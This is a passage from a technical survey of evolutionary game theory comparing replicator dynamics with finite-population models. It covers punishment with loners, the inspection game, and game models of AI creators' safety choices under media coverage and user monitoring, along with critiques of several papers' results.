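In the rare-mutation limit, the population therefore consists entirely of punishers 87% of the time. The figure was 94% under the infinitely strong selection of the previous section, and punishers prevail here for the same reasons. With 1,000 players, the drift that eventually replaces punishers is ten times slower, and their share of the time rises to about 97%. Without loners, the population consists entirely of defectors more than 99.99% of the time, because a single punisher among 99 defectors takes over with probability 2 × 10⁻¹².

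*Punishing and abstaining for public goods* found a different result in the deterministic model. Depending on its starting point, the population reaches either a mixture of cooperators and punishers or an endless oscillation without punishers.

The dividing line follows from the payoffs above. If x_D is the share of defectors, a punisher earns 1.2x_D less than a cooperator, so the ratio of punishers to cooperators falls whenever defectors are present. Once only contributors remain, defectors can invade unless at least 10% of the population are punishers. A population that starts with fewer than one punisher for every nine cooperators can therefore never settle on a stable mixture. If all four strategies start with equal shares, the population settles on a stable mixture in which a little over a third are punishers. The ratio argument also holds for the Fermi rule's mean-field equation at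 every β.

When mutations are rare, punishers can avoid this handicap because a punisher mutant often appears in a population of loners, where it has no defectors to fine and no cooperators to compete with. Under the replicator equation, all four strategies are present from the start, and punishers decline relative to cooperators as long as defectors survive.

Noise can also favour contributors who don't pay for punishment. *Revisiting institutional punishment in the N-person prisoner's dilemma* (2024) studies players who can pay for a public good and also for an institution that fines free riders. For some parameters, noise helps players who pay only for the public good take over, even as N goes to infinity. This requires their initial share to shrink as a small power of N, which the replicator equation cannot represent because it has no N.

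### Antisocial punishment

In the four-strategy game, only contributors can punish, and they punish only defectors. In experiments, however, some defectors punish cooperators. In a 2011 paper, David Rand and Martin Nowak therefore let any player punish any other. Cooperation collapsed in this larger game, which has 24 strategies, each combining one of three roles (cooperate, defect or abstain) with three yes-or-no choices about whom to punish.

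Julián García and Arne Traulsen replied in 2012 that the collapse depends on involving loners in punishment. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2025) compares the three versions for 100 players at an intensity of selection of 1. If loners can neither punish nor be punished, nine strategies remain, and cooperation is as common under strong selection as it is with the original four. It is much rarer with all 24.

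Adding one strategy at a time to the embedded chain shows why. The table keeps N = 100, β = 1 and the earlier payoffs:

| Strategies | cooperators | punishers | defectors | loners | added strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original four | 4.7% | 86.5% | 2.6% | 6.1% | – |
| plus defectors who fine contributors | 4.7% | 86.5% | 2.5% | 6.1% | below 0.1% |
| plus defectors who fine loners | 1.3% | 46.9% | 1.4% | 3.4% | 47.0% |

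Defectors who fine contributors have no defence against loners, so loners replace a population of them as quickly as one of ordinary defectors. But a loner among defectors who fine loners earns 1 − 4 = −3. Only ordinary defectors can replace a population of these defectors, and only by drift, so it lasts as long as a population of punishers.

Under replicator dynamics, no population of defectors is stable in the original game, because loners can always invade. With the extra strategy, a rare loner earns less than the defectors if more than a quarter of them fine loners. Defection then becomes a stable outcome alongside the mixture of cooperators and punishers.

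García and Traulsen's reply therefore identifies the decisive assumption, but whether it is right depends on the situation and can't be settled mathematically. In their example of a group hunt, someone who stays away cannot see who contributed and so has no basis for punishing anyone. Whether the hunters can punish the absentee is a separate question. In their earlier work on the structure of mutations, García and Traulsen also noted that loners are essential to cooperation in finite populations, although they predominate only a small share of the time.

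### Crime and inspection

*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) studies a game between two populations. Citizens choose whether to commit a crime, which brings a gain g and, if an inspector catches them, a penalty p. Inspectors choose whether to inspect, which costs k and brings a reward r if they find a crime. In this game, p > g and r > k.

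If x is the share of criminals and y the share of inspectors who inspect, crime is the better choice when y < g/p, and inspecting is the better choice when x > k/r. The only Nash equilibrium is the mixture x = k/r, y = g/p. The paradox in the title is that the penalty p does not affect the equilibrium crime rate. A higher p only reduces the inspection needed to keep crime at k/r.

The replicator equation has the same property. For N citizens and M inspectors it is, up to a common factor,

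dx/dt = x(1 − x)(g − py) and dy/dt = (N/M) y(1 − y)(rx − k).

Every path that starts with all strategies present is a closed orbit around the equilibrium, and crime averages k/r over each cycle. (Ishikawa and Fontanari also call these orbits limit cycles, but unlike limit cycles, these orbits do not attract nearby paths.) The Fermi rule's mean-field equation also gives closed orbits.

In the finite model, 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors copy members of their own population. A player copies with a probability proportional to the role model's advantage in a single game and never copies someone who did worse. The model uses this rule instead of the Fermi rule. There is no mutation, so each population eventually becomes uniform. Ishikawa and Fontanari ran 100,000 simulations for each setting, starting with both strategies at 50% in each population and using r = 4 and k = 1.

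Crime nearly always died out when the penalty was either very high or barely above the gain from crime. Penalties in between were the least effective. With a high penalty, the deterministic orbit passes close to x = 0, where chance can easily remove the last criminals. With a low penalty, the orbit passes close to y = 1. Chance then removes the last inspectors who do not inspect, and crime slowly disappears under permanent inspection.

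These orbits explain the simulations better than Ishikawa and Fontanari's other explanation, that a high penalty slows inspectors down because all copying probabilities are divided by the largest possible payoff gain. The same divisor applies to citizens, so it hardly affects which change comes next. That depends on p being large compared with r and k, which makes punished criminals change their behaviour much faster than inspectors do.

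If there are very few inspectors per citizen, the outcome depends on the initial crime rate and hardly at all on the penalty. When initial crime is below k/r, inspectors do better by not inspecting. They soon all stop, and crime then spreads to the whole population of citizens. When initial crime is above k/r, all inspectors soon inspect and crime dies out.

This resolves the paradox only if there is no mutation. Suppose mutants occasionally appear, and mutation within each population is equally likely in either direction. When one population is uniform, players in the other always know which strategy has the higher payoff, and under this copying rule a mutant with that strategy is certain to take over. The populations then cycle through the four uniform states in this order: no crime without inspection, crime without inspection, crime with inspection, and no crime with inspection. In the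 rare-mutation limit, they spend exactly half the time with all citizens committing crimes, whatever the penalty.

Under the Fermi rule with rare mutation, the penalty does matter, but the U-shape disappears. With g = 4, r = 4, k = 1, β = 1 and equally frequent mutants in both populations, crime prevails 82% of the time at p = 4.1, 50% at p = 5 and 44% at p = 100. A penalty barely above the gain is now the worst choice, because law-abiding mutants seldom take over from criminals when their advantage is only 0.1. Ishikawa and Fontanari's simulations show which strategy disappears first, starting from an even split, not how common crime is in the long run.

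### Media reports on AI products

In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) ask whether media coverage alone could lead companies to make safe AI products. In their model, creators choose between making safe and unsafe products. Users always adopt, never adopt, follow good media or follow bad media. Bad media make random recommendations.

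In one setting, users give up 0.05 in payoff to use good media, which are right 90% of the time. They gain 0.4 from adopting a safe product and lose 0.8 from adopting an unsafe one. Creators gain 0.4 from each adoption and give up 0.1 to make a product safe.

In the deterministic analysis, the state with no adoption and only unsafe products is stable for all parameters that Correia da Fonseca and colleagues consider realistic. For one set of parameters, 38.6% of the starting points they tried led to this state. From the others, the populations kept cycling. Good media make safety the better choice for creators. Users then stop paying for information and adopt everything, which lets unsafe creators exploit them and makes good media worthwhile again.

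The finite model has 100 users and 50 creators who use the Fermi rule at β = 1, with a mutation rate of 1/N (0.01 for users and 0.02 for creators). Correia da Fonseca and colleagues started 100 runs with no adoption and only unsafe products. The populations consistently left this state and reached high levels of cooperation. They explain that mutation leaves the finite model without truly stable states.

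This explanation is correct, but it does not separate the effect of mutation from that of finite population size. When nobody adopts, a safe creator earns only 0.1 less than an unsafe one. At β = 1 selection against safe creators is therefore weak, and adding a mutation rate of 0.02 to the mean-field equation keeps about 26% of creators safe. A user who follows good media then earns only 0.014 less than one who refuses everything, so mutation can produce a sizeable group of followers. These followers reduce the payoff that creators lose by being safe, so more creators become safe, and following good media soon earns more than refusing everything. An infinite population with these mutation rates would therefore leave the state too.

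Rare mutation gives the opposite result, even in a finite population. With the same payoffs, population sizes and β, the embedded chain spends about 96% of its time in the state with no adoption and only unsafe products. To leave that state, the chain usually needs a safe creator to take over against selection, which happens about once in 1,400 attempts. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues report that their results hold only if the mutation rate is above some threshold. They used rates several times 1/(N ln N), which are too high for the embedded chain to describe their simulations.

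The figure of 38.6% is less certain. The printed equations for users contain an extra factor, 1 − x_i, which the replicator equation does not have when there are more than two strategies. This factor does not affect the stability of the state without adoption, but further from that state it changes how fast the strategies grow relative to one another. If the program used the printed equations, the share of starting points that lead to the state without adoption under the replicator equation may differ from 38.6%.

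### Checking an AI system or trusting it

In Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, users deal with the same creator for ten rounds and can pay to monitor whether its AI system is safe. Trust means monitoring less often. Users have five strategies:

- Always adopt, without monitoring.
- Never adopt.
- Tit-for-tat, which monitors every round and stops adopting after unsafe behaviour.
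- A trusting version of tit-for-tat, which monitors only a quarter of the time after three safe rounds.
- A distrusting version, which monitors only a quarter of the time after three unsafe rounds.

Each round, users gain 4 from adopting a safe system and lose 0.8 from adopting an unsafe one. Creators gain 4 when users adopt their system, lose 0.5 if they make it safe, and incur a penalty v if it is unsafe and users adopt it.

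Bashir and colleagues use the replicator equation to classify the states in which each population uses a single strategy. With these payoffs, non-adoption with unsafe systems is always stable. Universal adoption of safe systems is stable only if the penalty exceeds the cost of safety. The cost of monitoring does not affect the stability of either state.

Their numerical solutions, however, depend strongly on that cost. At v = 0.1, a low monitoring cost leads to safe systems. At a monitoring cost of 0.5 the populations oscillate, and at a cost of 1 adoption collapses. Bashir and colleagues connect the low-cost case with the state in which everyone adopts and all systems are safe, but by their own condition that state is unstable here, because 0.1 is less than 0.5.

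A mixture explains the pattern better. When monitoring costs 0.1, safe and unsafe creators earn the same if 89% of users always adopt and 11% use trusting tit-for-tat. These two user strategies also earn the same if 93% of creators are safe. The replicator equation has closed orbits around this mixture, and the other three user strategies earn less there. Ordinary and trusting tit-for-tat monitor an unsafe creator in every round, so they can beat unconditional adoption only if monitoring costs less than 0.72, which is the harm a user avoids by leaving after one round out of ten. The distrusting version monitors unsafe creators less often, so its limit is about 1.5, but at a cost of 1 it is the best choice only when about 16% to 20% of creators are safe. When fewer are safe, users do best not to adopt at all, which fits the collapse of adoption at that cost. Bashir and colleagues dismissed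 such mixtures as impossible, but their algebra is wrong for systems that harm users.

The finite analysis uses 100 users, 100 creators, β = 0.1 and the rare-mutation limit. With monitoring at 0.1 and v = 0.1, the embedded chain gives these time shares:

| State | Share of time |
|---|---|
| users monitor, creators safe | 69% |
| users never adopt, creators unsafe | 21% |
| users always adopt, creators safe | 6% |
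| all other states | 4% |

In Bashir and colleagues' model, cheap monitoring can largely replace a penalty above the cost of safety. Creators are safe 75% of the time, although the penalty is only a fifth of that cost. Bashir and colleagues nevertheless conclude that safe adoption requires a penalty higher than the cost.

The two approaches disagree most about monitoring. Users usually monitor in the finite population, but only 11% do in the deterministic mixture. Weak selection causes the difference. When creators are safe, a user who always adopts earns 0.1 more than a tit-for-tat player, who monitors. With β = 0.1 and 100 users, a single always-adopting mutant takes over a tit-for-tat population with probability 0.016, only slightly above the 0.01 for a neutral mutant. Populations of monitoring users therefore last a long time. The replicator equation has no drift, so the same small advantage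 steadily reduces monitoring until unsafe creators return.

Bashir and colleagues also simulated agents who learn from their own rewards instead of copying others. With more exploration, cooperation survived higher monitoring costs, and creators still cooperated 56% of the time when the cost was 2. Bashir and colleagues attribute this to exploration keeping users varied, whereas rare mutation leaves them uniform. The media model supports this explanation, because frequent mutation there also keeps enough informed users in the population to make safety worthwhile.

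### Using one approach to check the other

Saponara, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains*, use the replicator equation to look for a mixture of strategies that the embedded chain would miss. In their game, players take turns choosing whether to pass or to end the game and keep the larger share of a growing sum. Players using some strategies reason one or more steps ahead about their partner, with errors that may be biased towards later and larger rewards. Players using another strategy aim for the highest payoff without considering their partner.

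With 100 players, the Fermi rule, β = 0.063 and rare mutation, the population spends about 80% of its time at three of these strategies. For two of them, a single mutant of either strategy takes over a population of the other with a probability above 1/N. As the Snowdrift game showed, this can happen if each strategy earns more when it is rare. Saponara and colleagues therefore applied the replicator equation to the three strategies and found a stable mixture in which 60% of players reason one step ahead with a bias towards later rewards and 40% do not consider the partner.

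The mixture of the two strategies matters if mutants appear before one strategy takes over. Saponara and colleagues also solved the full process with mutation for these two strategies, and the solution confirmed that they coexist.

### How much depends on the list of strategies?

García and Traulsen (2025) argue that modellers often choose strategies by hand and that this choice influences the result. They recommend including all strategies of the same complexity, stating who can observe and affect whom, and connecting the assumptions to empirical findings. One of their examples is the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 3, S = 0, T = 4, P = 1 and a 0.9 probability of another round.

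The usual three strategies are always cooperate, always defect and tit-for-tat. This list is biased, because two of the three cooperate with each other in every round. The complete list has the eight strategies from the previous section that respond only to the partner's last move. For 20 players at β = 1, the embedded chain gives:

| | three strategies | eight strategies |
|---|---|---|
| tit-for-tat | 72% | 67% |
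| always defect | 24% | 19% |
| always cooperate | 5% | 1% |
| cooperate once, then always defect | – | 10% |
| the other four | – | 3% |
| average rate of cooperation | 76% | 71% |

The difference is modest at β = 1 but grows as selection weakens. At β = 0 all strategies have equal time shares, so players cooperate in 67% of moves with three strategies and 50% with eight. A modeller who includes only three strategies could mistake part of that 67% for an effect of reciprocity.

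Under the replicator equation, equal initial shares lead to full cooperation with either three or eight strategies, but the path differs. With three, tit-for-tat grows faster than always defect from the start. With eight, always defect first exploits the other strategies and rises from 12.5% to more than 40% of the population before tit-for-tat overtakes it. Other initial shares could lead to different final outcomes, and each equal share is smaller when more strategies are listed.

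The choice of strategies therefore affects the two approaches differently. In the embedded chain, mutants of every included strategy appear, so the population can spend time in even a rarely successful strategy or pass through it to reach another. Under the replicator equation, a strategy with a share of zero has no influence, and one that always earns less than another eventually disappears. But a state that looks stable may be unstable against a strategy the modeller left out, and a new strategy can create a new stable state, as defectors who fine loners do.

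Some effects of adding strategies occur only in finite populations. In models of indirect reciprocity, players use a partner's reputation to decide whether to help, and a social norm determines how each action changes a reputation. García and Traulsen compare two versions with 50 players. In the first, everyone shares one norm and players choose among four rules for when to help, and cooperation is common. In the second, players can also use any of 16 norms, giving 64 strategies, and cooperation collapses. Players who act alike but hold different norms earn the same payoff, so drift can change the norms until cooperation fails. Without noise or mutation, the replicator equation would leave the relative shares of such players unchanged.

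The longer list can also change which strategy wins without much changing the amount of cooperation. *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation* studies a game in which players may signal that they intend to cooperate before they choose. With four strategies in a well-mixed finite population, the usual winner signals and then defects. With all eight, the winner defects without signalling. Deception's apparent success in the four-strategy model arises because the model includes too few strategies that compete with signalling defectors.
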